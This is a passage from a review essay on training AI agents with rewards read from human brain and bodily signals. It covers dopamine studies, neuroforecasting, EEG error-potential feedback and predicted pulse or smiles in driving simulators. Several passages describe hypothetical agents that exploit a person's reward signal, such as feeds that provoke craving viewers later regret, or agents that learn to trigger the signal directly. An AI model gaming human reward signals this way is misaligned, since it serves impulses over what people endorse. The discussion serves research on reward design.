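Artificial bursts of dopamine can produce learning, as in the blocking experiment, but they do not always make a cue valuable. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments in which researchers activated rats' dopamine neurons while the rats learned about cues. The rats associated the cues with whatever came next, including events that had no value, but the cues did not acquire value of their own.

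On the standard account, an engineer who treated dopamine as reward would give an agent no credit for expected successes. The rival accounts imply other mistakes. If ANCCR is right, an agent could collect reward by repeating a cue that no longer leads to anything the person wants, because dopamine would still respond to the cue. If dopamine strengthens associations of any kind, a burst may show only that two events are related, not that either was good. On all these accounts, rewards strongly affect dopamine in the ventral striatum, so activity there is evidence of reward but not a measurement of it.

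### What people choose, want and like

There is good evidence that reward signals follow preferences. *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* describes an experiment in which monkeys could receive juice from two gambles. One paid 0.5 or 0.8 millilitres with equal probability, and the other paid 0.1 or 1.2. Both average 0.65 millilitres, but the monkeys' choices showed that they valued the wider gamble more. When the researchers fed the recorded dopamine responses into a temporal difference model, it also learned a higher value for the wider gamble, which showed that the responses tracked the juice's value to the monkeys and not simply its volume.

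In people, fMRI studies find that very different rewards activate overlapping brain regions. *The prediction of market-level food choices by the neural valuation signal* (Kislov, Shestakova and colleagues, 2023) summarises two large analyses that found this overlap, one of 87 studies of money, food and erotic pictures and the other of 206 studies of reward. The overlap does not prove that a given level of activity represents the same value for each kind of reward. Levy and Glimcher tested this for money and food. They found that activity in both the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked the value of each, but only the ventromedial prefrontal cortex represented both on a common scale.

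Activity that rises with value on average may still be a poor guide to a single decision. Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017), in *When Brain Beats Behavior*, scanned 30 people while they decided whether to help pay for 36 documentary films on the crowdfunding website Kickstarter. Each person had $5, and one randomly chosen decision counted for real. Activity in the nucleus accumbens and the medial prefrontal cortex was higher before people agreed to fund a film. A model using activity from selected brain regions predicted 57.8% of decisions correctly, where guessing would give 50%. A model using people's own ratings of the films predicted 86.4%, and adding the brain data did not improve it (85.7%). However, people rated the films after making their choices, and may have adjusted their ratings to match.

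Kislov and colleagues found the same in 22 people who chose dishes from a restaurant menu. Activity in the ventral striatum did not significantly predict how many of them picked each dish, but their answers to three questions about liking, familiarity and price explained 69% of the variation.

The signal could also follow either of two preferences, which the psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson call wanting and liking. Wanting is the pull that makes an animal pursue something, and liking is the pleasure of getting it. Researchers assess liking in rats by facial expression, since rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes. Rats that have lost almost all their dopamine stop seeking food and will starve unless someone feeds them, but they still lick their lips when an experimenter puts sugar in their mouths. Animals with unusually high dopamine work harder for sweet food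 without showing more pleasure at its taste. Berridge and Robinson conclude that dopamine drives wanting and that liking depends on other chemical systems. Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* that short bursts of dopamine directly drive an animal's response to a cue, as well as teaching it what the cue predicts.

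An agent trained on a wanting signal could learn to supply things that people pursue but do not enjoy. An endless feed of short videos might score well if each clip made the viewer eager for the next, even if the viewer later regretted watching. Unlike a record of clicks, ratings of pleasure would show whether the viewer enjoyed the videos as well as wanted them.

Electrical self-stimulation produces the reward signal without any external reward. James Olds and Peter Milner reported in 1954 that rats with an electrode in certain parts of the brain would press a lever repeatedly to receive a small current. *Dissociable contributions of phasic dopamine activity to reward and prediction* describes a more precise modern version, in which stimulating only the dopamine neurons was enough to start and maintain reward-seeking, even at intensities matched to natural activity. In one sense, these experiments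 support the second premise, because an animal that works for the stimulation evidently wants it. But the signal no longer shows that the animal has found food, water or anything else that normally produces it. The same would be true of a person's reward signal if an agent learned to provoke it.

### Wanting something and endorsing it

People sometimes want things they would rather not want. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an unwilling addict, who craves a drug but also wishes to be free of the craving. Measuring the craving, even perfectly, would not reveal that wish.

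Heroin also comes up in a debate among AI alignment researchers about whether a person's values are located in the brain's reward system. Many reinforcement learning programs have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic uses the errors in its estimates to train the actor. In the brain, the dopamine system and the regions connected to it resemble a critic. Some researchers propose that human preferences are largely this critic's estimates. If they are right, engineers who build an agent with the same design could find its values in one place and perhaps edit them.

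Opponents of this view point out that heroin would strongly excite almost anyone's reward system, yet most people do not want to take it. They attribute this refusal to what the actor has learned over a lifetime. Extracting only a person's reward circuitry would produce a system that assigns heroin a very high value, and would lose the information that the person rejects it.

Supporters answer that the critic evaluates imagined outcomes as well as real ones. A person who considers taking heroin can also imagine withdrawal, poverty and the loss of friends, and the critic gives those a very low value. On this view, the critic does lead the person to refuse, as long as they think of the consequences. Supporters accept that habits can run without the critic, and that the actor's past learning may lead to choices that conflict with the critic's current evaluations. Both sides are extrapolating,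 because most of the detailed evidence on the brain's critic comes from animals that expect food or drink within seconds.

The disagreement matters less for brain recordings than it seems, because both sides accept that the response to the drug itself would be high. If the supporters are right, an engineer should record the response to a plan whose consequences the person has thought through. But the sensors and decoders described earlier mostly record a person's reaction to what an agent has just done, which is closer to the response to the drug.

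Research on self-control suggests that some valuation signals do include long-term goals. In 2009 Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel scanned dieters who were choosing between foods. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex varied with both taste and healthiness in dieters who resisted tasty but unhealthy food, but only with taste in those who did not. *Can we have a second helping?*, a preregistered replication, found the same ventromedial pattern but did not find strong support for the original explanation, in which a region on the side of the frontal lobe brings health into the valuation. The replication also warns that brain-scanning studies have traditionally been small, which leads to exaggerated effects, and that different reasonable analyses of the same scans can give different results.

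The dieting result only partly supports the third premise. Ventromedial activity reflected health in people who acted on their goal, but their choices already showed that. In people who failed to do so, the signal matched their actions rather than their stated goal. Ratings and button presses can also record an impulse. But people can say that they wish to eat better or stop taking a drug, and engineers can train a reward model on those statements.

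### Forecasting what crowds will choose

Brain activity has sometimes forecast the behaviour of large groups better than the scanned people's own answers. After the Kickstarter campaigns had closed, Genevsky and colleagues tested which measures from their 30 participants had forecast the results. Half of the 36 films had reached their funding target. Forecasts based on the participants' ratings and choices were correct 52.9% of the time, which was no better than chance. Forecasts based on activity in the selected brain regions were correct 59.1% of the time, equivalent to about 21 of the 36 films, compared with 18 by guessing. Only activity in the nucleus accumbens contributed significantly. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex predicted the participants' own choices but not which films were funded.

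A second experiment with 32 people and 36 other films gave a similar result. Predictions were 55.8% accurate using ratings and choices, and 61.1% accurate using brain activity. But 22 of those films failed to reach their target, so always predicting failure would also have been 61.1% accurate. The researchers compared their models with 50% accuracy, and describe balancing the two outcomes only in their analysis of individual choices. The link between accumbens activity and funding was statistically significant in both experiments, which is better evidence than the percentages.

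Simple facts about the films also helped predict which were funded. In the first experiment, 83% of the films advertised with a face were funded, compared with 50% of those advertised with text and 17% of those that showed a place or object. Each category had 12 films, so a rule that predicted success for faces and failure for everything else would have been right for 26 of the 36 films, or 72%. This rule relies on hindsight, and accumbens activity still helped predict funding when the researchers controlled for the type of picture. Even so, the rule shows that the participants' ratings were easy to beat.

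Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, offer an explanation that divides an option's value into a part most people share and a part specific to the individual. In their account, accumbens activity reflects a quick emotional response that people largely share. The medial prefrontal cortex then adds memories, circumstances and personal concerns, which matter for the individual's decision but are noise in a forecast about other people.

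To test this, they analysed scans of 32 people from the crowdfunding work and 33 from an experiment with online videos. They then asked 2,956 internet users about the same films and 992 about the same videos. For the films, they compared the quarter of users most like the scanned group in age, education and similar characteristics with the quarter least like it. In the most similar quarter, the scanned people's choices explained 19% of the variation in the films' popularity and their brain activity explained 21%. In the least similar quarter, their choices explained only 8%, but their brain activity still explained 23%. For the videos, the scanned people's choices explained almost none of the variation in either quarter, while their brain activity explained about a fifth in both.

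These results suggest that brain data are most useful when the people available for testing differ from the people the forecast is about. The film scans were not new, so the results are not a fresh confirmation of the original finding. The internet users' preferences correlated only weakly with real market outcomes (0.12 for films and 0.24 for videos). Asking thousands of people would therefore not have been a reliable substitute for the scans, but forecasting survey answers is also different from forecasting a market.

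Kislov and colleagues tried the method on a year of sales of 78 dishes at a restaurant chain, with mixed results. Sales did not correlate significantly with activity at a location in the right ventral striatum taken from an earlier forecasting study (r = 0.15) or at a location taken from a review of many studies (r = 0.20). Sales did correlate significantly with activity at a third location (r = 0.28, about 8% of the variation in sales), which the researchers chose because it had responded more to dishes that their own participants liked. Unlike in the crowdfunding studies, the participants' choices and ratings also predicted sales. Adding activity from the third location to all the other information raised the variation explained from 28% to 33%.

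In the largest test so far, *Brain activity explains message effectiveness*, Scholz, Chan and colleagues pooled raw data from 16 fMRI experiments, with 572 people and 739 messages such as advertisements, health campaigns and crowdfunding appeals. They found that activity related to reward and to thinking about other people was higher for messages that worked better, both on the people in the scanner and on large audiences. According to Dolan (2026), in *Neuroimaging data reveals a "common currency" for effective communication*, activity related to thinking about other people still predicted success with large audiences after the researchers controlled for participants' own reports. An engineer who recorded activity only in reward regions might therefore miss some of the information that predicts a message's success.

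The researchers told Dolan that the effect at the population level was small, with a standardised difference of d = 0.22. With a difference of that size, the more successful of two messages would produce the higher activity about 56% of the time. The co-authors had run all 16 experiments themselves. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Brain Activity Reveals What Makes Persuasive Messages Stick* notes that the strength of the link varied between settings for reasons the researchers cannot yet explain.

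Genevsky and colleagues argue that the accumbens response, which they measured over the first four seconds of each film description or video, forecasts crowd behaviour well because it comes before most personal considerations have entered the decision. The activity that generalises best across people may therefore be the least useful for learning what they would endorse on reflection. This limitation need not concern an advertiser, who wants to know what people will click on, share or buy, whether or not they are glad afterwards.

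### Comparing one person with another

Averaging a group's responses can produce a useful forecast even when the individuals have little in common. In the film experiment, Genevsky and colleagues report an intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement, of 0.44 between people's accumbens responses and 0.27 between their medial prefrontal responses. The accompanying statistics indicate that these figures describe the reliability of the whole group's average. A standard formula converts the reliability R of an average over n people into the typical correlation r between two of them:

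r = R / (n − (n − 1)R) = 0.441 / (32 − 31 × 0.441) ≈ 0.02

One person's accumbens responses to the films would therefore have barely helped to predict another's. Some of this reflects noise in the scans rather than differences in taste, but either way, an agent trained on one person's signal would learn little about anyone else.

Combining people's signals also requires a common unit. fMRI measures a percentage change in blood-oxygen signal, whose size depends partly on a person's blood vessels. Suppose an agent must choose between options X and Y for three people. In the first person, X produces a change of 0.6% and Y 0.1%. In each of the other two, X produces 0.1% and Y 0.2%. X has the higher average, at 0.27% against 0.17%. If the designer instead rescales each person's responses so that their preferred option counts as 1 and the other as 0, Y wins by two to one. Choosing X is fair if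 the first person really cares more, but if that person merely has more responsive blood vessels, Y is the fair choice. The scans can't distinguish these cases. Economists call this problem the interpersonal comparison of utility, and it arises with brain recordings just as it does with button presses and ratings.

Researchers also scan a narrow group of people. The average age in the two crowdfunding experiments was 23 to 24, and the Tufts fNIRS participants were similarly young. Herzog and colleagues used recordings only from men. Kislov and colleagues selected regular customers of the restaurant chain who owned a car or property and high-grade home appliances. Most participants in the pooled study of messages came from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and Dolan notes that the findings might differ elsewhere because culture shapes communication.

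Age is another difficulty. Many studies have found stronger striatal responses to reward in adolescents than in adults, though not all agree, and the blood-flow response itself changes with age. A designer who pooled raw signals could unintentionally give teenagers more influence than older people. Genevsky and colleagues also screened out people with recent substance abuse, as is common in such studies. This makes the scans easier to interpret, but it excludes many of the people whose reward signals are most likely to conflict with what they would choose for themselves.

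## Rewarding agents with error signals read from the scalp

In the studies that Poole and Lee reviewed, almost every agent trained on brain signals learned from error-related potentials (ErrPs). During training, a person watches the agent act, and a decoder uses the EEG recorded just afterwards to estimate the probability p that the action looked wrong to the person. Software converts p into a reward and adds it to any reward the task provides. The agent then updates its policy, and the process repeats.

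Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, combine the two rewards like this:

r_total = r_env + α(0.5 − p)

Here r_env is the task reward and α (alpha) is the weight of the brain signal. With α at 0.3, the brain signal adds 0.12 to the reward when the decoder's estimated probability of error is 10%, subtracts 0.12 when it is 90%, and adds nothing when it is 50%. Kim's thesis uses 1 − p, which would still reward the agent at 50%. Neither formula has the potential-based form that guarantees the best policy stays the same, so a large enough α can change which policy is best.

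Training this way is slow because the agent has to pause after each action. Kim, Shin and Jang trained for 250,000 steps, which would take a watcher 104 hours at a typical pace of 1.5 seconds per step. Some researchers therefore chose tasks that an agent can learn in under a hundred actions. Others asked for feedback only when the agent was unsure, or collected labels in one short session and trained a model to give feedback in the person's place. Several replaced the live watcher with EEG replayed from an earlier experiment, or with a program that simulated the feedback by judging each action correctly with a chosen probability.

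### ErrPs as the only reward

In 2010 Iturrate, Montesano and Minguez taught a simulated robot arm to pick the middle of five objects. As Poole and Lee describe it, the arm received +1 when the decoder found no ErrP. When the decoder found one, the arm received −0.5 or −1, depending on the severity of the mistake. The arm learned the task, but Poole and Lee class the experiment among the proof-of-concept studies, which did not set out to compare algorithms. By 2015 Iturrate and colleagues had used brain signals to teach navigation in worlds with 8 and 13 locations.

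Ehrlich and Cheng used live EEG to teach a humanoid robot where to look. The robot chose one of three objects, and a person guessed which one from its gaze. A screen then showed whether the guess was right, and the person's EEG response to the screen determined whether the robot received a reward of +1 or −1. The program controlling the screen already had the answer, so it could have rewarded the robot without EEG.

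*Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, the 2017 study whose decoder accuracies appear earlier, made better use of knowledge that only the person had. Seven people worked with a simulated robot arm and seven with a real one, including two who did both. The arm could move left, right or forward, and had to learn which movement a person meant by each of three hand gestures. With the real arm, people chose their own gestures, so only they knew whether the arm had moved correctly. The reward was 1 if the decoder found no ErrP in either of two overlapping time windows, and 0 otherwise. Each gesture started a separate trial, and the arm's movement had no consequences for later trials, so the learner never had to work out which of several past actions had earned a reward.

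The real arm made an average of 4.9 wrong moves in 60, and the simulated arm 9.6 in 90. Random choice would have been wrong two-thirds of the time. Before each session, the researchers had trained the learner on another person's gestures with simulated, perfect feedback, three times for each type of gesture. This pre-training explains part of the low error count. But the simulated arm also made significantly fewer mistakes in the second half of the session than in the first, and pre-training doesn't explain that improvement because EEG was the only feedback during the session. One participant also repeated the task without pre-training, and learning remained stable.

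The detection rates for the real arm are based on only 34 mistakes across all seven people, or four to seven each. The decoder missed three of six mistakes in one person and three of seven in another. The arm still moved correctly 90% and 88% of the time with these two people, so it seems to have needed little correction.

ErrPs can also train the decoder of a different brain signal. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues describe a system by Roset and colleagues in which a network translated a person's motor activity into a command to open or close a hand, and an ErrP decoder gave it feedback when the command was wrong. Over four sessions on different days, the network's accuracy rose from chance towards that of the ErrP decoder, which was 68.8% for control participants and 64.2% for people with spinal cord injuries.

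A 2026 review, *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, selected 13 studies from the previous nine years, all of which took place in laboratories.

### Collecting the feedback before training

An agent with a longer task needs far more practice than a person can watch. In *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals*, Akinola, Wang and colleagues (2019) therefore limited the person's involvement to one session. Their simulated wheeled robot had to cross an area of 11 by 12 metres without hitting obstacles. At each step it could move 0.3 metres forward or turn 30 degrees. It received a reward of +100 for reaching the goal, −100 for a collision and −1 for every other step. This reward is called sparse because a robot moving at random almost never reaches the goal.

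Each participant first spent 20 minutes watching the robot move at random, while a shortest-path program labelled every move as right or wrong. The researchers trained the ErrP decoder on about 600 of these moves. The participant then watched the robot attempt the task for 25 minutes, and the decoder supplied about 1,000 live labels. A small network learned from these labels to predict which actions the participant would approve of.

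The person then left, and the robot trained on the sparse reward alone. At first the approval network chose the robot's actions in 80% of episodes, and this share fell steadily, reaching zero halfway through training. EEG was never part of the reward, but it guided the robot towards the goal often enough for it to learn from the task reward. A bad decoder could therefore slow training but could not change what counted as success.

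The method worked for five of the seven participants, whose decoders were 60 to 67% accurate. It failed for the other two, whose decoders were 56% and 57% accurate, and the published learning curves show only the five successes. Akinola and colleagues compared it with training on the sparse reward alone, which failed, and on a richer reward that also penalised distance from the goal and facing away from it. In tests with simulated feedback, agents guided by labels of at least 60% accuracy learned about as well as those with the richer reward. No robot learned from button presses. The shortest-path program could also give the right action at every step, although the researchers point out that calibration could be done in a smaller room where labels are easy to obtain.

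Wang and colleagues extended the method so that the network also estimated its own confidence. The robot requested feedback only on actions where confidence was low, and kept a second store of labels only for cases where confidence was high. According to Poole and Lee, this version learned faster than the original in both the navigation task and a reaching task, and helped even with decoders that were 55 to 60% accurate. EEG needs no button press, but each request still takes the person's time, because they have to watch the robot perform the uncertain action.

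*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (Xu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) used EEG signals in the agent's reward. Five people watched an agent play three grid games in which it moved a cursor to a target, caught a falling egg or found its way through a maze. In the simplest version, the agent lost points whenever the decoder detected an error-related potential (ErrP), and every training step needed a label. The maze required about 2,070 labels per person, which would take 52 minutes of watching at 1.5 seconds per label. Yet each person's session for a game lasted under 15 minutes, and the researchers averaged the results of ten training runs. Most of the feedback in this version must therefore have come from stored recordings.

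In the second version, the people watched only 10 or 20 games, which a program had generated beforehand. With 20 games, this took about 506 labels, or 13 minutes. Xu and colleagues then treated the watcher as an expert who usually, but not always, prefers better actions. The probability that this expert would choose action a in state s is

π(a|s) = exp[(Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ]

where Q is the long-run value that the person seems to give the action, V(s) makes the probabilities add up to one, and τ (tau) sets how often the expert departs from the best choice. Training adjusts Q until actions without an ErrP have a high probability and actions with one have a low probability. Because the model deals in probabilities, a single false label makes an action look somewhat worse without ruling it out.

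The agent needs a reward for each step, so the researchers worked backwards from these long-run values. Leaving out a correction that smooths the result, the extra reward is

r_a = Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, a′)

The reward r_a is the value of the present action minus the discounted value of the best next action, which leaves the worth of the present action by itself. The agent received the game's reward plus r_a times a weight that started at 3 and fell to 1.1 after 80 episodes and 0.15 after 240.

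Agents trained this way learned the maze 2.25 times as fast as agents that received only the win-or-lose reward, and used 75.56% fewer labels than agents given feedback on every step. Poole and Lee note that all the agents eventually reached the best performance in such simple games, so the experiment shows only faster learning.

Training a decoder requires examples of right and wrong moves, but anyone who can supply them for a new task has little need for a person to watch the agent. To avoid this circularity, Xu and colleagues trained the decoder on the egg game, where the right move is obvious, and used it unchanged in the maze. Its area under the curve, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen error a higher score than a randomly chosen correct move, was 0.81. A decoder trained on the maze itself reached 0.89, and one trained on the cursor game reached only 0.69.

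### What wrong labels cost

Suppose that the true reward for an outcome is +1 or −1 and that the decoder flips it with probability e. A true +1 then arrives as +1 with probability 1 − e and as −1 with probability e, so its average is

(1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e

A true −1 averages −(1 − 2e). The gap between any two actions shrinks by the same factor, so at e = 0.25 it halves. The number of samples needed to tell two averages apart grows with the inverse square of the gap, provided that the rewards vary about as much as before. Halving the gap therefore means that the agent needs roughly four times as many samples:

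| Decoder accuracy | e | Remaining signal, 1 − 2e | Samples needed, compared with perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.6 times |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 4 times |
| 67% | 0.33 | 0.34 | 9 times |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 25 times |
| 55% | 0.45 | 0.10 | 100 times |

The number of labels needed rises steeply as decoder accuracy approaches chance, which may explain why a few percentage points separated success from failure in the navigation experiment. By this measure, 1,000 labels at 60% accuracy are equivalent to about 40 perfect ones, and at 56% to about 14. The shrinkage also affects the balance with the task reward, so if α stays the same, a person with a weaker decoder has less influence on the agent.

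Repetition averages out random errors, but if e depends on the situation, the worse action can end up with the higher average. Suppose that action A turns out well 80% of the time and action B 60%, so that their true average rewards are 0.6 and 0.2:

| Action | True average | Average if both are flipped 25% of the time | Average if A is flipped 40% and B 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
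| B | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

In both cases the two error rates average 25%, and no action is misread more than half the time. But in the last column B ranks above A, which could happen if A's outcomes were harder for the watcher to see.

Xu and colleagues found that real decoders do vary in this way. In the maze, accuracy varied more among wrong moves than among correct ones. The decoder detected 77% of errors in which the agent moved to a new square, but 72% of those in which it stayed where it was, for instance by walking into a wall. With rewards of ±1, the average penalties would be 0.54 and 0.44, so the agent would treat standing still as the milder mistake. Xu and colleagues suggest that people's brains respond more strongly to errors that matter more to them. A simpler possibility is that a move across the screen is easier to notice than the brief blink that marked a collision with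 a wall.

### Robot arms and replayed recordings

The recent experiments from Korea University use a harder task and a less direct link to the brain. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, trained a simulated arm to pick up a can and carry it past a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle and a loaf of bread. The researchers replayed the public EEG recordings used in Kim's thesis instead of recording people as they watched the arm. They ran each of the 12 people's data through a decoder trained on the other 11.

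The brain reward was 1 − p. One comparison arm received only a sparse reward for success and penalties for collisions, and another also received a dense reward for following the ideal path. In the last third of 150,000 training steps, the arm with the brain reward succeeded in 39% of attempts, compared with 0% for the sparse reward and 54% for the dense one. Kim, Shin and Lee describe the brain reward as comparable to the dense reward, but that description is too favourable given the gap of 15 percentage points.

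They also suggest that the arm took less efficient paths than the densely rewarded one because it was following human preferences, such as keeping a safe distance from objects. The recordings cannot support this explanation, because the people recorded had never seen the arm, the can or the loaf, so their brains could not have registered how close the arm came to the objects.

In November 2025 Kim, Shin and Jang used the same recordings with a seven-joint arm, the centred reward 0.5 − p and a range of weights:

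| Weight α | Success rate | Standard deviation | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sparse reward only) | 0.22 | 0.38 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 1.86 |

Success rose from 22% without the brain reward to 37% at a weight of 0.3, and fell to 14% at 0.5. The standard deviations are close to the largest possible for these averages, which suggests that the arm tended to either master the task or fail almost completely. Kim, Shin and Jang do not state how many runs each row represents. With five runs, the standard error of the 15-point improvement would be about 26 points, so the improvement could easily be luck. With 60 runs, or five for each of the 12 decoders, the standard error would be about 8 points, and the improvement would be close to two standard errors.

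These figures give little support to Kim, Shin and Jang's claim that small and moderate weights reduced collisions. Collisions increased at weights of 0.1 and 0.2 and barely fell at 0.3, while the standard deviations ranged from 9 to 16. The fewest collisions occurred at 0.5, which they attribute to excessive caution caused by amplified noise. The reward formula allows another explanation. If p is usually below 0.5, an arm that does nothing alarming receives a small reward on every step, and at a high weight these rewards can compete with the reward for finishing.

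The July experiment tested weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and 0.7 worked best. The two experiments used different reward formulas and lengths of training, so a weight that works well in one setting is weak evidence of what will work in another.

More basically, it is unclear how either team matched the recordings to the arm's actions. Kim, Shin and Jang write only that they streamed the recordings through the decoder in sequence. If the order was unrelated to the arm's actions, the reward carried no information about them, and any benefit came from something else, such as the effect of a random bonus on exploration. If a program instead chose an "error" recording whenever the arm made a mistake, the feedback came from the program, and the EEG only added realistic noise. Training an arm on the same recordings in shuffled order would have helped to separate these explanations, but neither paper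 reports such a test. In either case, the experiments do not show that a person's reactions can teach an arm this task.

### Brain signals against ratings and key presses

Xu and colleagues argue that ErrPs are better than deliberate feedback. They asked online workers to watch an agent in a maze and press one key for each correct move and another for each wrong one. At 1.5 seconds per move, workers who labelled at least half the moves correctly identified 74.1% of correct moves and 53.4% of wrong ones. At 0.5 seconds, these figures fell to 56.4% and 21.6%. In a separate group of 12 people, EEG decoders correctly identified an average of 70% of correct moves and 73% of wrong ones.

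The comparison favours EEG in several ways. The workers were anonymous and paid online, whereas the EEG participants sat in a laboratory. A move without a key press counted as a failure, but the decoder always produced a label. Pressing a key only for mistakes would also have been easier, and most workers said they needed 1.5 to 3 seconds or longer. Xu and colleagues did not train an agent on the key presses, so the experiment compares only the labels, not what an agent can learn from them.

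Luo and colleagues trained agents on people's preferences between two short clips of a simulated robot, either stated openly or decoded from EEG. In the EEG version, as Poole and Lee describe it, a person silently chose the better clip and the computer then picked one at random. An ErrP indicated that the computer had picked the other clip. The decoder was right 67% of the time on average. For most participants, the agents trained on EEG learned slightly more slowly and performed slightly worse than those trained on openly stated preferences. Luo and colleagues also reported that they could collect preferences faster with EEG, a result that Poole and Lee want to see replicated.

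The most direct comparison of EEG with ratings as live feedback comes from a virtual reality study, *Neuroadaptive Haptics* (Gehrke, Koselevs and colleagues, 2025). Participants wore a headset and a touch-simulating glove and picked up virtual objects. Each time, the object changed colour, either alone or with a sound, a vibration in the glove, or both. An agent tried to find the combination that best matched the person's expectations. According to the preprint's abstract, the agent performed comparably whether it learned from ratings or from EEG.

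The published version, *Neuroadaptive haptics* (2025), reports less favourable results. Fourteen people first used a slider to rate how consistent each of 140 pick-ups felt with real life. The researchers trained a decoder for each person to tell pick-ups rated above that person's median from those rated below it, and the decoders were 70% accurate. Eight people then completed two further rounds, in which the agent chose the feedback for each pick-up and learned either from new ratings or from live EEG. A round ended when the agent had chosen the same feedback combination five times in a row.

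With ratings as feedback, the agent settled on the combination that the person had originally rated highest in three of eight cases. With EEG, it did so in two of eight. Picking one of the four combinations at random would also be right in two of eight cases on average, so neither kind of feedback clearly worked.

The number of steps before the agent settled did not differ on average between the two methods, but the difference varied from person to person, with a standard deviation of 11.6 steps. The researchers had decided in advance to call the methods equivalent if the average difference was reliably less than five steps, and the test did not show this (p = 0.26). The published article at one point wrongly treats that result as evidence of a real difference. With eight people, the data are compatible with no difference or with a difference of seven steps in either direction.

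The failure with ratings suggests that the decoder was not the main problem. People's ratings barely separated the four combinations, and the only reported difference between two of them was that vibration scored higher than sound. Ratings of the colour change alone and of vibration alone also rose during the first round, so the favourite from that round may no longer have been the favourite when the agent was learning. The EEG decoder may also have partly detected the vibration itself instead of the person's opinion of it. It learned from the second after each grab, when the glove was vibrating in half the trials, although the researchers subtracted an early part of the signal to remove this interference.

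The researchers blame the small number of pick-ups, since the agent typically settled after 25 to 30. More pick-ups would give it a better chance of averaging out the noise, but the researchers warn that longer sessions tire people and let their ratings drift further.

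## Training agents on predictions of human bodily and emotional reactions

Live feedback requires people to spend long hours watching, so some researchers record people's reactions to a set of scenes once and train a neural network to predict the reaction from the scene. The network then supplies the reward by estimating, at each training step, how a person would have reacted to the agent's camera image. The network in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Zhuang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) makes 204 predictions per second, so it could score a million training steps in about 82 minutes.

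Designers have to trust the network's predictions for scenes without recorded human reactions. Early in training, an agent often gets into situations that human drivers avoid, so the recordings contain few examples of them. The network also receives only the scene as input, so it cannot account for anything else that shaped the person's reaction. A network trained to predict a driver's fear may only detect nearby obstacles, which a simulator can label automatically. The human recordings are worth collecting only if they add information that such labels lack.

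### Pulse and smiles in a driving maze

McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, trained a network to predict the strength of a driver's fingertip pulse from the view ahead. This pulse weakens when people are startled or anxious, because their bodies divert blood from the skin to the muscles and vital organs. For the training data, four licensed drivers each steered a simulated car through a maze for about 20 minutes while an optical sensor recorded the size of each pulse, which the researchers rescaled to between 0 and 1. The network predicted low values, which indicate stress, near walls and in tight turns.

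The agent's reward combined the prediction with a task reward:

r_total = λr + (1 − λ)r_pulse

Here r is the task reward, r_pulse is the predicted pulse, and λ (lambda) sets the balance between them. The three tasks were to drive fast, to get far from the start and to reach a goal. A collision ended the attempt and subtracted 10 points. On average over ten training runs, agents with λ at about 0.25 learned faster than agents with the task reward alone, and learned sooner to avoid collisions. When λ was very low, the car stayed safe by hardly moving. McDuff and Kapoor also tried starting with the pulse alone and reducing its weight to 1/N in the Nth attempt. This produced longer drives without a collision than a fixed λ of 0.25, and by the end almost all of the reward came from the task.

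Part of the benefit may come from a general incentive to keep driving rather than from the signal's link to fear. Like Kim's reward of 1 − p, the predicted pulse is never negative, so the car collects more reward the longer it drives without crashing, even if the prediction is meaningless. Training a car on a constant reward of the same average size would measure this effect.

McDuff and Kapoor tested one alternative on the speed task. They replaced the predicted pulse with 1 − e^(−d), where d is the distance to the wall, and the car trained on the predicted pulse did better. They concluded that the network had learned more than distance, such as the danger of turning at high speed. But the formula is a poor measure of danger. If d is in metres, the reward has already reached 0.95 at 3 metres, so it is almost the same there as on an open road. The formula also ignores the car's speed and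 direction.

It is also unclear how well the network predicted the pulse. The main results use a network trained on one driver, whose typical error on new data was 0.189, compared with 0.339 for random guesses. If those guesses were spread evenly between 0 and 1, always guessing 0.5 would have given an error of

√(0.339² − 1/12) ≈ 0.18

A network that ignored the image would have done slightly better by this measure. The trained network may still have ranked scenes correctly. McDuff and Kapoor also report similar driving results with the other drivers' networks, two of which clearly beat a constant guess.

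*Modeling Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning* (Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor, 2019) used smiles instead. Five people each explored a similar maze for about 11 minutes while software scored their smiles from a webcam, and a network learned to predict the smiles from the view ahead. The researchers added the predicted smile to the score that a network imitating a human driver gave each of five steering angles. They did not train an agent on this reward. They also tested the predicted pulse by adding it to the steering scores in the same way.

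In 2,000 seconds of driving, the imitating network had 38 collisions without either prediction, 27 with predicted smiles and 23 with the predicted pulse. If collisions are independent, the drop from 38 to 27 is about 1.4 standard errors, and the drop to 23 is about 1.9. Predictions of fear and delight had similar effects, although the two reactions are very different. Both prediction networks may have learned to favour open space ahead, where drivers are calmer and perhaps happier.

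With predicted smiles, the car covered more ground per attempt, at 1,059 square metres compared with 727, because it drove for longer before crashing. It covered slightly less ground per second, at 13.3 square metres compared with 13.8, although Zadok and colleagues present smiles as a way to encourage exploration.

### A fear signal without human recordings

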